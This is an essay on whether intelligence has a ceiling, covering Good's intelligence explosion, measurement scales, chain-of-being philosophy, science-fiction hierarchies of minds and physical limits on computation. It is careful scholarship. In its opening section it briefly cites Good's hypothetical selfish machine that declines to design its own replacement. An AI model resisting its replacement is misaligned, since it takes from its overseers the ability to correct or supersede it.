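# Limits to intelligence and the idea of ranks of superior minds

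## What it would mean for intelligence to have a limit

Whether intelligence has a limit depends on how capable any mind, living or artificial, could become, and what would keep it from improving further. AI researchers mostly inherited the question from an argument about machines that design machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an intelligence explosion.

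The idea was a little older than that paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, traces Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to 1959 and finds a forerunner in the mathematician John von Neumann's 1949 lectures. Von Neumann proposed that automata below a critical size can only build automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, which can then do the same.

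Good's argument shows that such a machine would be better than people at designing machines, but it doesn't show that a better machine always exists or that the improvements stay large. If each generation added half as much ability as the one before, the machines would improve forever, but their total gain would never reach twice the first gain.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already considered what might stop the process. He imagined a selfish machine that declines to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, as a business or country can when it is too large. (He preferred other explanations for why people aren't cleverer: a neuron may already be about as small as it can be without too much noise,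 and a head about as large as a body can carry.) Machines might also stall at work that needs an immense memory but only modest intelligence, such as retrieving information, translating, and writing uninspired music. Good called this possibility a "ceiling" and bet against it. He also wrongly guessed that the explosion would arrive in 1978, which is some reason not to rely on his odds. In a note after the essay, the editor raised a different worry, that some scientific problems may be so hard that even a very capable machine would take a very long time to make progress on them.

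### Three separate questions

These worries raise three separate questions: whether a ceiling exists, where it lies relative to humans, and how fast anything could approach it. Answering one does not settle the others. An ability that rises by one unit each time its age grows tenfold has no ceiling, yet after the first century it would need another nine hundred years to gain one more unit. There could also be a hard ceiling far above every human that machines reach within a decade.

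Other writers divide the subject similarly. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) separates how much more capable than humans AI could become from how easily it could get there. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), distinguishes how smart machines can get in principle from how quickly they will get smarter.

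"Ceiling" can mean a level that no mind could pass, a level that no mind with given resources could pass, or the best that one kind of technology can do. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power. Good's uninspired machines would have hit a technological ceiling of this kind, and Good suggested that specially bred human geniuses might then find a way past it.

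Saying where a ceiling lies relative to humans requires reference points. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, on nearly all of them. Genewein and colleagues make the second definition fairly concrete by requiring the system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology because experts with unlimited technology could build a superintelligence and give it the problem, and then nothing could count as exceeding them. In the DeepMind report, both definitions rest on a continuous scale, the Legg-Hutter score, which is a theoretical measure that averages success over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight.

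Headroom on a task is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Superintelligence can exist only if a great many tasks have a lot of headroom.

The speed of AI progress is easier to measure in inputs. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so halving the operations a program needs counts the same as doubling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, with considerable uncertainty in both directions. At that pace, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade. It is much less clear how much this would improve AI's abilities. They allow for anything from linear to exponential growth in what the best AI can do, and for still faster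 growth if AI speeds up AI research.

### Built-in and external constraints

A built-in constraint follows from logic, physics or the nature of thinking itself, and nothing can loosen it. An external constraint comes from a mind's surroundings, such as the supply of energy, chips or data, the time experiments take, or the law. Money, effort or patience can often loosen an external constraint.

Genewein and colleagues list six limits that would hold even for a superintelligence. Physics limits how fast signals travel, how fast matter can compute and how much information a finite region can hold, and it sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather run in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely enough. Finite space and energy rule out some arrangements of matter, and building the others takes time and resources. Incomplete knowledge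 and imprecise measurement restrict what anyone can predict or control. Complexity theory shows that the worst cases of some solvable problems require an impractical amount of computation, though approximate answers often require far less. Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem show that logic puts some questions beyond any algorithm.

The limits from physics, complexity and logic are built in. The others are partly built in and partly external. Better instruments remove only some ignorance. The wait for an experiment is mostly external, since a good enough simulation could shorten it, but nobody can simulate everything.

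Human brains already work under all six limits, so the list alone leaves open how much room there is above them and is not evidence that the ceiling is low. Genewein and colleagues concede a similar point, that it is hard to tell from the six limits whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a full human brain.

External constraints can take effect sooner. The DeepMind report cites an estimate that high-quality text for training AI will run out later this decade, and adds that more capable systems might generate good training data for themselves. If they can't, one way of building AI would slow down, which would matter for forecasts but would be almost no evidence about the limits of minds in general.

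### Why the answer depends on the measure

Any claim that intelligence is taking off, slowing down or stopping presupposes a scale, and the choice of scale can decide the answer. Chess is a good place to see this because chess has a precise one. The Elo system rates players so that the gap between two ratings predicts their results. If one player leads another by D points, then

odds in the leader's favour = 10^(D/400)

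and the leader's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is odds/(1 + odds). A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%. A lead of 400 gives odds of ten to one. An Elo rating is a logarithm, in other words: adding points multiplies odds.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 Elo points a year. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes the best programs' rise from about 1500 points in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011 as "strikingly linear". A gain of 37.6 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.24, so a linear rise in rating at that rate means that the odds grow by about 24% a year, compounded. The table shows this growth for a program that starts level with an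 opponent and gains 37.6 points every year while the opponent's rating stays the same.

| Years | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 376 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 752 | 76 to 1 | 98.7% |
| 30 | 1,128 | 661 to 1 | 99.85% |
| 40 | 1,504 | 5,754 to 1 | 99.98% |

The program's progress is steady when measured in rating points and exponential when measured in odds. Its percentage score is close to the maximum of 100 after twenty years, but the odds have no upper limit. That doesn't guarantee that any real player can keep improving. Ord uses chess to criticize papers that describe progress in the game as merely linear, because it is unclear which description is right.

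The same problem affects the returns to computing power. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power goes with about 242 more Elo points, and they concluded that linear improvements require exponential increases in computing power. But a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of winning by about four. Measured in odds, the returns still diminish, but they suggest a limit much less strongly.

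Some conclusions survive a change of scale. Ord notes that if a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm, so Elo points and odds give the same answer about whether there is a ceiling, even when their curves have different shapes. Percentages can give a different answer because they map an endless scale onto a finite one. Ord's example is reliability. Suppose engineers track the average time a machine works between mistakes, and on some date that number goes to infinity. This looks dramatic on a graph, but it only means that the share of answers the machine gets right has reached 100% on one kind of task. The machine may still lack abilities that nobody was testing.

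### Bounds and ranks without a single scale

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, was asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether intelligence has an upper bound. He replied that this is a bit like asking whether strength has one. Strength comes in many forms, and the question has no definite answer until someone specifies the form and the conditions.

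He then considered some conditions. With no restriction on computation or program length, he thought there is probably no bound. With computation fixed, at 10^40 operations for instance, there has to be one. Each operation comes from a finite set, so there are finitely many sequences of 10^40 operations, and by any given standard one of them is the best or several tie for best. This is a real limit for minds with given resources, but the argument doesn't establish how good the best program is or how anyone would find it, and which program is best may depend on the standard.

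Christiano's other case was a mind with a definite goal, in a box somewhere in the universe. Some way of behaving would serve that goal best, so this case also has an upper bound. He doubted that anything physical could reach it, because working out the ideal behaviour would almost certainly involve simulating every universe the mind might be in.

The comparison with strength also suggests that if intelligence is many abilities and not one quantity, it may make no sense to speak of higher and higher levels of it. People disagree even about what to measure. According to Ord, the AI researcher François Chollet holds that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. On that view, a quick learner who knows little could rank above a slow one who knows a great deal.

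*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* answers a version of this objection, citing the computer scientist Ernest Davis as someone who has made it. The piece is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence. It agrees that intelligence isn't a single number, that more hardware won't always produce more of it, and that progress can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But it argues that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, and humans are still far more intelligent than chimpanzees.

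One mind can be said to rank above another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. This rule doesn't require combining scores across tasks, and it doesn't matter whether the scores are in Elo points, odds or percentages, since all three put the minds in the same order. But many pairs of minds can't be ranked this way. Genewein and colleagues describe current AI models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI, so by this rule neither a current model nor a typical person ranks above the other. The definition of superintelligence loosens the rule slightly, from every task to nearly every task, and also needs no single scale.

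So the objection doesn't rule out ranks of minds. The chimpanzee comparison is evidence that one large step has happened. We would need separate evidence to show that there is another step above humans, let alone several.

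## Superior minds in philosophy and fiction

People believed in ranks of minds above the human one long before anyone thought of building such a mind. Medieval Christian and Islamic thinkers placed everything on a single scale, the great chain of being, which ran from God down through angels, humans, animals and plants to minerals. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, several writers used what they could observe of the lower part of the chain to argue that the upper part existed.

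### The chain of being

John Locke gave the clearest of these arguments in *Of the Names of Substances*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He saw no gaps between the kinds of living things below humans. Some fish have wings, seals live both on land and in water, some animals seem to reason as well as some people do, and the lowest animals hardly differ from the highest plants. He argued that an infinitely wise and powerful maker would probably continue these gradual steps above humans. He also reasoned that there are probably far more species above us than below, since humans are much further from God's infinite perfection than from nothing at all.

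The gradation among animals gives little support to the idea that there are minds above ours, because we would see smooth steps below us whether we stood halfway up the scale or at the very top. The argument for higher minds depends on the premise about God's design, and the claim that there are more species above us than below also assumes that species are spaced fairly evenly along the scale. Darwin later explained the near-continuity of living things by common descent, which leads us to expect intermediate forms between relatives but gives no reason to expect anything cleverer than all of them.

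Another of Locke's ideas, that we form our idea of any mind by reflecting on our own, has lasted better. To imagine an angel, we increase human knowledge, will and power, and to imagine God we increase them to infinity. Locke thought there could be many kinds of spirit that differ in properties we have no idea of and so cannot picture. He compared our understanding of human nature to that of a countryman who sees the hand of the famous Strasbourg clock move and hears it strike, but knows nothing of its springs and wheels. He thought that God knows the mechanism behind human nature and that angels possibly do. If Locke was right, people who try to describe superior minds will mostly describe faster or better-informed versions of themselves.

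Alexander Pope put the chain into verse in the 1730s. In *Essay on Man, Epistle II*, superior beings watch a mortal work out the laws of nature and show off Newton "as we show an ape". Pope meant this to deflate human pride, and he goes on to ask whether the man who could predict the paths of comets could explain one movement of his own mind. Yet the superior beings recognise Newton's wisdom, so he and they must have something in common, which makes the image less humbling than it first seems. In *Essay on Man, Epistle I*, the steps between neighbouring natures on the chain are tiny, but nobody can climb them, because these natures long to join but never pass an "insuperable line".

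Immanuel Kant tried to rank minds using physics. In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), he assumed that human thought depends on the body, whose coarse fibres and sluggish fluids slow it down. He reasoned that planets further from the sun get less heat, so their inhabitants must be made of lighter, more easily moved material to live on so little of it. Newton's calculations seemed to confirm this, since they put the densities of Earth, Jupiter and Saturn in the ratio 400 to 94.5 to 64. Kant concluded that minds get quicker and clearer with distance from the sun.

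Humans ranked in the middle. Kant quoted Pope's lines and took them almost literally. On Jupiter or Saturn, Newton would be seen as an ape, while on Mercury or Venus the people Kant considered the least civilised on Earth would be seen as Newtons. Kant also argued that Jupiter's ten-hour rotation suited quicker creatures. Five hours of daylight would be enough for them, but humans would spend most of it getting up, dressing and eating.

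Kant thought this relationship was almost a demonstrated certainty. Newton's densities were roughly right, but Jupiter and Saturn have low densities because they consist mostly of hydrogen and helium, and nobody has found inhabitants on either. Belief in such beings was common at the time. History Today's *Aliens and the Enlightenment* cites Soame Jenyns, a member of parliament whose scale rose from stones through Newton to the inhabitants of other planets and then the angels, and Benjamin Franklin, who thought God had created many beings vastly superior to man. By the end of the century, even the strongest telescopes had produced no firm evidence of life elsewhere. Still, Kant's ranking had the advantage over Locke's that it could be proved wrong, because he proposed a mechanism that made some minds better than others and used it to predict where the better ones lived.

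### Asimov's Foundation novels

Isaac Asimov's Foundation series, which he wrote between the early 1940s and his death in 1992, has many hidden minds that steer other minds. The mathematician Hari Seldon develops psychohistory, a statistical science that forecasts the behaviour of very large populations, and foresees the fall of the Galactic Empire. He sets up two Foundations to shorten the dark age that follows. The First Foundation is strong in the physical sciences. The Second, which hides on the old imperial capital, Trantor, studies the mind and keeps Seldon's plan for a Second Empire on course.

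The Second Foundation's members are telepaths who can sense and adjust other people's emotions. They recruit across the galaxy and train their recruits for years, and the best become Speakers, who govern the rest. Their mental powers, Seldon's mathematics and a network of agents who send in reports set them apart from ordinary humans, but they reason like very clever, very well-trained people.

They are also fairly easy to hurt. Their work depends on secrecy, because psychohistory stops working when the people it describes know too much about it. After the First Foundation learns that they exist and builds a device whose "mind static" causes them pain, they sacrifice a group of their own agents to convince their enemies that the whole organisation has been wiped out. More than a century later, a shielded First Foundation warship fights Stor Gendibal, one of the most gifted Speakers, to a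 draw.

The Mule is a mutant with similar powers who works alone. He turns enemies into devoted followers, takes one planet without a fight, and then conquers the First Foundation. Psychohistory did not predict him because it deals with populations, and he is a single mutant. Again, his advantage is power over emotions. He is cunning, but other people outthink him. He leaves Bayta Darell's mind alone because she was kind to him of her own accord, and she works out who he is just in time to stop him learning where the Second Foundation is. Later the First Speaker, who leads the Second Foundation, waits until the Mule despairs, then takes control of his mind and sends him home to rule peacefully. The Mule is sterile, and his empire falls apart after his death.

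*Foundation's Edge* (1982) introduces a larger kind of mind. Gaia is a planet on which people, animals, plants and even rocks share one consciousness, though each keeps some awareness of its own. Penguin Random House (2020) adds, in its description of the next novel, *Foundation and Earth* (1986), that privacy is incomprehensible there. Gaia exceeds humans in scale and memory, and its mental powers exceed the Second Foundation's. Gendibal discovers this when he finds an alteration in the mind of a farm woman, Sura Novi, that is far too delicate for any of his colleagues to have made.

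The Second Foundation steers the First, and Gaia steers the Second, which is as close as the series comes to placing one rank of minds above another. At the end, Gaia sends the representatives of both Foundations home believing that they have won small victories and that Gaia doesn't exist.

Yet Gaia can't settle the most important question in the book, who should shape the galaxy's future. It leaves the decision to Golan Trevize, a First Foundation politician with a gift for reaching the right conclusion from incomplete data. EBSCO's summary of the series refers to the "objective rightness" of his intuitions. If one mind ranks above another only when it does at least as well on every task, Gaia doesn't rank above Trevize.

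Trevize has three choices. Amazing Stories' *The Foundation Trilogy Reread* quotes Novi, Gaia's agent, describing two of them. An empire run by the First Foundation would be a military one that lives by strife and eventually dies by it, as the old Empire did. An empire run by the Second Foundation would be paternalistic, kept going by calculation in a kind of living death. Gaia's alternative is Galaxia, an extension of its group mind to the entire galaxy.

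Trevize's reasons for choosing Galaxia do not depend on its being wiser than a human being. He first picks it because it is the only choice he can reverse, since it will take so long to form that there will be time to stop if he is wrong. In the extract from *Foundation and Earth* on AbeBooks, he is still worrying about the decision, and his companion Bliss, who is part of Gaia, reminds him that he expected neither of the other empires to stay stable for long. By the end of that novel he has found a reason that satisfies him better. Seldon's science rested on the assumption that humans are the only intelligent species it must account for, and if something from another galaxy attacked, a divided humanity might lose.

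In Asimov's novels, the galaxy-wide mind Galaxia remains a plan. His characters have faster-than-light communication. Without it, a single thought would take tens of thousands of years to cross such a mind.

R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot almost twenty thousand years old whom Trevize finds on the Moon, has secretly influenced all the others. He helped to create both the Galactic Empire and Gaia, and under a false name he pushed Seldon to turn psychohistory into a practical science. The telepathic powers he received from another robot, Giskard, also help him, but his age and information explain most of what he achieves. It is much less clear that he thinks better than the best humans. He and Giskard imagined something like psychohistory thousands of years before Seldon, but it took a human mathematician to make it work. Like Gaia, he also relies on Trevize's judgement about Galaxia.

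Daneel has two main limits. The first is the laws built into his brain, which forbid him to harm people. He and Giskard add a further law that puts humanity as a whole first, but a robot has great difficulty knowing what benefits humanity. Giskard's uncertainty about this destroys him when he acts on the new law. The second limit is Daneel's own complexity. His latest brain is thousands of times more advanced than his first, which lasted ten thousand years, but it is failing after six hundred and is too fragile for him to design another. This technological limit on robot brains is the clearest example in the series of a ceiling on a mind. Daneel hopes to get past it by merging with the living brain of a child.

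Asimov's hierarchy rests mostly on each group's ability to watch and influence the groups below it without their knowledge. This requires good information and a way of changing people's minds, but not a higher kind of thinking.

### Barriers between levels

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a mind that thinks differently from ours. His *Golem XIV* (1981) consists mainly of lectures by a supercomputer that the American military builds for strategy but that takes up philosophy instead. Lem's official website, Lem.pl, reproduces the book's instructions for people about to talk to Golem for the first time. According to these instructions, Golem has neither personality nor character in any sense that humans would intuitively understand, although it may act as if it had both. Lem commented that writing the lectures had convinced him that a brain can be separated from a personality, and that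 simulating a personality would constrain Golem's mind. Lem did amplify some human abilities, but he also found one way around Locke's problem by removing personality, which people tend to assume every mind must have.

In its final lecture, Golem explains that a mind can keep improving within one zone until it reaches the limits of its design. It then meets a barrier, which Golem calls a zone of silence. To cross, the mind has to rebuild itself as a different kind of mind, without knowing beforehand whether the result will think better, think in a way it can't return from, or stop thinking altogether. Golem has already crossed at least one barrier. Another machine, Honest Annie, seems to have gone further and doesn't speak to people. Eventually Golem goes silent too, and the humans never find out whether it moved up a level or broke down.

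Golem offers analogies for all this but no proof. Lem said that most of the book's opinions were magnified versions of his own, and that readers should take the story of Golem's parting from humanity with tongue in cheek. The basic idea is still reasonable. Anyone who improves a design by small changes can reach a point where every small change makes it worse, even though a very different design would be better. For example, engineers couldn't have turned a propeller aircraft into a jet by adjusting the propeller.

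This argument supports only a barrier to gradual self-improvement. A mind that can't grow past the barrier might still build a successor beyond it, because engineers can start again from scratch. In Lem's own story, humans are below a barrier and build Golem, which is above it. I. J. Good had this route in mind for his ultraintelligent machine.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), by the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the limit on a mind's intelligence depends on its distance from the centre of the galaxy. In the Unthinking Depths near the core, even human-level thought is impossible. Earth is further out, in the Slow Zone, where people think normally but nobody can build a superhuman AI or travel faster than light. Faster-than-light travel and much cleverer machines become possible in the Beyond, the next zone out. The Transcend, outside the Beyond, is home to godlike minds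 called Powers. A ship loses the use of its best computers as it travels inward.

In Vinge's plot, researchers at the edge of the Transcend wake an ancient and malevolent Power, and the only effective defence is to push the boundary of the Slow Zone outward until it engulfs the Power. The Slow Zone's limit on intelligence follows from physical law, so no cleverness can lift it, but a mind can escape it by moving. The constraint is built-in for a mind that has to stay put, but more like an external one if the mind has a fast enough ship.

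Vinge invented the Zones so that he could set a story in the far future and still have human characters who matter. In his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel that they couldn't see past that point. Nothing in astronomy supports the reason he invented for computers working worse nearer the centre of the galaxy.

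### Numbered levels

Orion's Arm, a fictional universe that volunteers have been writing together online since about 2000, has the most detailed ranking of minds. Its contributors turned Lem's barriers into an imaginary science called toposophy, a name they credit to him. In this science, a mind can add memory, processors or neural tissue, and each improvement makes the next one easier, but eventually more capacity stops improving the quality of its thought. To go further, it has to build a new mind with a different basic structure and give that mind its memories. The contributors call this an ascension. Very little of the original personality may survive, and goals that once mattered a great deal can become irrelevant, so some characters think of ascension as reincarnation and many avoid it.

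The encyclopedia's best argument for barriers is that a pet insect still wouldn't understand complex mathematics if someone made its brain a thousand times faster or gave it a thousand times more working memory. This is probably right, and it shows that speed and memory aren't always enough. But it doesn't show that humans face a similar barrier. Humans have language and writing, and can learn new methods of thinking from each other, which an insect can't do at any speed.

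*Singularity Levels* from Orion's Arm, mainly by M. Alan Kazlev, sets out six levels above ordinary people and animals. In this setting, a "node" is a very large computer, and some enclose whole stars.

| Level | Typical form | What the level makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SI:1 | A body that may be human-sized | Thought thousands of times faster than ours; solutions to problems no human can solve |
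| SI:2 | An advanced cyborg body | Abilities that stand to SI:1 as SI:1 stands to ours |
| SI:3 | A moon-sized node or several asteroid-sized ones | Crude wormholes |
| SI:4 | Several moon-sized nodes or a huge "Jupiter" node | Better wormholes and engines that need no propellant |
| SI:5 | Several Jupiter nodes, with some that enclose stars | Artificial universes that nobody can enter |
| SI:6 | Thousands of Jupiter nodes and star-enclosing nodes | Artificial universes that others can enter |

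Most of the table is about size and engineering. The levels look sharply separate partly because each is assigned its own hardware and inventions. Each level is also said to lead to results that the level below can't conceive of, yet there are fractional levels such as 1.1 and 1.2. The two claims are consistent if minds improve gradually between barriers and jump only when they cross one, but then a mind at 1.9 may have more in common with one at 2.0 than with one at 1.1.

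A bigger problem with checking any of this is that nobody in the story can determine a great mind's exact rating from a lower level, and the great minds don't usually reveal it. Ordinary people can observe how large such a mind is and some of what it builds. They have to take its word for the rest, so a real ranking of this sort would be nearly useless to anyone at the bottom.

The fictional scholars in *Maximum Toposophic Level* (Boese, 2011) also disagree about whether level six is the highest. Some hold that greater intelligence is impossible. Others think that the current top minds reached a dead end and that new minds could go further by another route. A third group believes that level seven is possible, but that any mind that reached it would inevitably be insane and would devastate the galaxy. They think this could explain why there is so little sign of other civilisations.

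In 2024 another contributor added a fourth view, that the numbers stop meaning much after six. Minds spread over millions of stars might be so different that it would not be useful to say two of them were on the same level. The same difficulty already arises with current AI models and people. Perhaps it gets worse as minds get larger and have more ways to differ.

The scholars of Orion's Arm leave open whether a chain of ascensions can go on forever, and whether every mind that crosses a given barrier becomes the same kind of mind. If crossing the same barrier can produce different kinds of minds, the levels form a tree rather than a ladder, and choosing a branch may be irreversible. If some branches never rejoin, there could be several highest minds, none of which outranks the others. There is also a conjecture that every sufficiently intelligent mind is limited by some barrier. This doesn't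 imply that there is a highest level, just as every whole number is smaller than the next but there is no largest whole number.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says he thinks there may well be a cosmic host, which he defines as an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of everything that exists. There are several ways this could be true. The universe is very large and perhaps infinite, so other civilisations may have built superintelligence somewhere. We may be living in a computer simulation, whose makers would have great power over us. Or there may be a god, as many religions hold.

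Members of such a host could have reasons to settle on shared norms. Even if they were too far apart to exchange signals, they might coordinate to some extent by working out what the others would accept. Bostrom argues that humans, who may be about to create a superintelligence of their own, would then have moral and prudential reasons to make it a good citizen of this wider society. He recommends humility, and compares people who insist that human norms must prevail everywhere to someone who ignores a society's customs because of their own convictions.

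The size of the universe greatly strengthens this argument if superintelligence is possible but rare, but not if it is impossible, since it then wouldn't arise on any number of planets. This argument for the host therefore assumes that minds can exceed human intelligence and isn't independent evidence that they can.

The members of Bostrom's host also don't have to be much cleverer than we are. Even if no mind can rise far above the human level, a civilisation a billion years older than ours could dominate its region through numbers, technology and accumulated knowledge, rather as Daneel does in Asimov's novels. Somebody who runs a simulation controls everyone inside it, including any who are brighter. The host is ranked by power, and may or may not also be ranked by intelligence.

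It is also uncertain whether a host's power would create norms for us. A powerful host would give us a prudential reason to comply only if it could affect us or things we care about, and we could guess what it wanted. Dominance alone doesn't make a preference morally right. We'd need a further reason to defer, for instance that the host has thought harder about ethics than we have, and its intelligence would then matter again.

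### Four claims to test

A story can show that an idea is coherent, because the writer follows it through many consequences and readers can look for contradictions. Orion's Arm, for example, shows that someone can believe in barriers at every level without believing in a highest level. But the author decides what happens, so a story can't show that the idea is likely. Agreement among several authors adds little, especially when they have read each other. When a story is about minds beyond human understanding, even its coherence is partly untested, because a human author can only describe such minds from outside or write their speeches with human thoughts.

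The accounts from Locke to Bostrom contain four claims that evidence could support or weaken. The most basic is that levels of intelligence above the human one are possible. Every account here assumes this claim or builds on it. Telepathy, great age and great size don't support it unless they lead to better thinking. To support it, we would need many tasks that could be done much better than humans do them, and some reason to think that a single mind could achieve most of that improvement.

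A separate claim is that the levels are discrete, with barriers between them. Locke believed that intelligence increases gradually from one kind of mind to the next, while Lem and Orion's Arm describe long plateaus with sudden steps. If the levels are discrete, adding resources to a fixed design should at some point stop helping, and a new design should produce a jump. Both effects would have to appear on more than one scale of measurement.

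Several of these writers also claim that lower minds can't understand higher ones, which the physicist David Deutsch denies. The claim can mean that we couldn't predict what a higher mind will do, that we couldn't have come up with its ideas ourselves, or that we couldn't follow those ideas even with a patient explanation and unlimited time. Only the last would mean that a lower mind could never understand a higher one. Asimov's characters never face that limit, since Trevize understands Bliss and Daneel well enough to argue with them once they decide to explain themselves.

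Never having seen a higher mind is not good evidence that there is a highest possible level. The minds of Orion's Arm might be stuck at level six because level seven is impossible, because they took the wrong route, or because minds at level seven can't be detected from below. A limit derived from physics or mathematics would be better evidence, though it might apply only to minds with given resources.

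## What physics allows

If thinking is a form of computing, the limits on what matter can compute apply to every mind, whether it runs on neurons, chips or something nobody has invented yet. The limits on erasing, processing, storing and sending information each hold only under certain conditions, which people often leave out when they quote the numbers.

### The energy it takes to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

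E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this comes to 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. The energy needed falls with temperature, and at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, it is a hundredth as much, as the futurist Anders Sandberg (1999) notes in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a study of planet-sized and larger computers.

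The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains why resetting a bit can produce heat. The laws of motion never turn two different microscopic states into the same one, so when a computer resets a bit that could have held 0 or 1, the information about its old value must go elsewhere. If it goes into another bit that the computer can read, it has only been moved. Otherwise it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

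The limit applies only to operations that lose information. Flipping a bit loses nothing, because flipping it again restores the old value. The operation AND, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. Von Neumann was wrong to guess that every logical operation must release a minimum amount of heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation with reversible steps alone. It keeps enough of its working to retrace every step, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to undo the working instead of erasing it. According to Sandberg, this takes only slightly more time and memory.

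A reversible computer can escape Landauer's limit for the calculation itself, but not for everything else it has to do. Error correction is irreversible because it turns several faulty states into one correct state. A mind that observes an unpredictable world also can't always undo what it has taken in, so it eventually has to erase something or run out of memory. Reversible computing doesn't help with the limits on speed, storage and signals, which apply whether or not the computer erases information.

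### Limits on speed and memory

In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest level needs a time of at least

t = h/4E

to reach a state that a measurement could tell apart from the first with certainty. Planck's constant, h, is 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, so one joule allows at most 6 × 10^33 such changes a second.

*Spacetime foam* (2008) reproduces the short proof. A quantum state is a combination of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The real part of the overlap between the system's starting state and its state at time t is a weighted average of the cosines of these oscillations. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this inequality to each cosine shows that the real part is at least 1 − 4Et/h, plus a term that vanishes whenever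 the whole overlap is zero. The two states are fully distinguishable only when the overlap is zero, which can't happen before t reaches h/(4E).

An older limit, named after the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann, is mc²/h, or 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram. He derived it in the 1960s by combining E = mc² with the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus-Levitin theorem gives a limit four times as high for the same mass. Lloyd reports that critics found Bremermann's argument faulty, partly because he misread the uncertainty relation. Landauer had a low opinion of all such derivations. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, he remarked that anyone can write E = h/t on a napkin and objected to people publishing such work.

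The theorem limits how fast a system can reach a state fully distinguishable from its starting one. To apply it to computers, Lloyd assumes that every logical operation requires such a change. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes quantum systems for which this assumption fails. Their computing speed grows without bound relative to their energy as the calculation gets longer. He argues that a firm limit on speed also needs limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast information can travel. In practice, the energy limit doesn't constrain the machines people use. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that conventional computers and most biological information processing run far below it, while quantum computers reach it if one counts only the energy that drives their logic gates.

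The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on storage. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light and ħ is h/2π. With the energy written as mass, this is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits × M × R, for M in kilograms and R in metres. A proton could hold 44 bits. One kilogram in a one-litre ball, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, could hold 1.6 × 10^42. The bound assumes an isolated region of finite size and energy, and it follows from quantum uncertainty, which prevents such a region from having infinitely many distinguishable states. It doesn't show that anyone could build a memory that good.

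### A one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these limits to a hypothetical computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass served as energy for computing, it would have 9 × 10^16 joules and could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among many slow logic gates would give the same total as concentrating it in a few fast ones.

Lloyd estimated the computer's maximum memory from the greatest entropy that a litre of radiation with that much energy could have. This gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits, roughly a hundred billion times less than Bekenstein's bound. The memory would have a temperature of almost 600 million kelvin and would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting errors would be an even bigger problem, because with only about one error in every ten billion operations, the computer would have to shed 4 × 10^26 watts of heat, about the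 total power of the sun, through the surface of a one-litre box.

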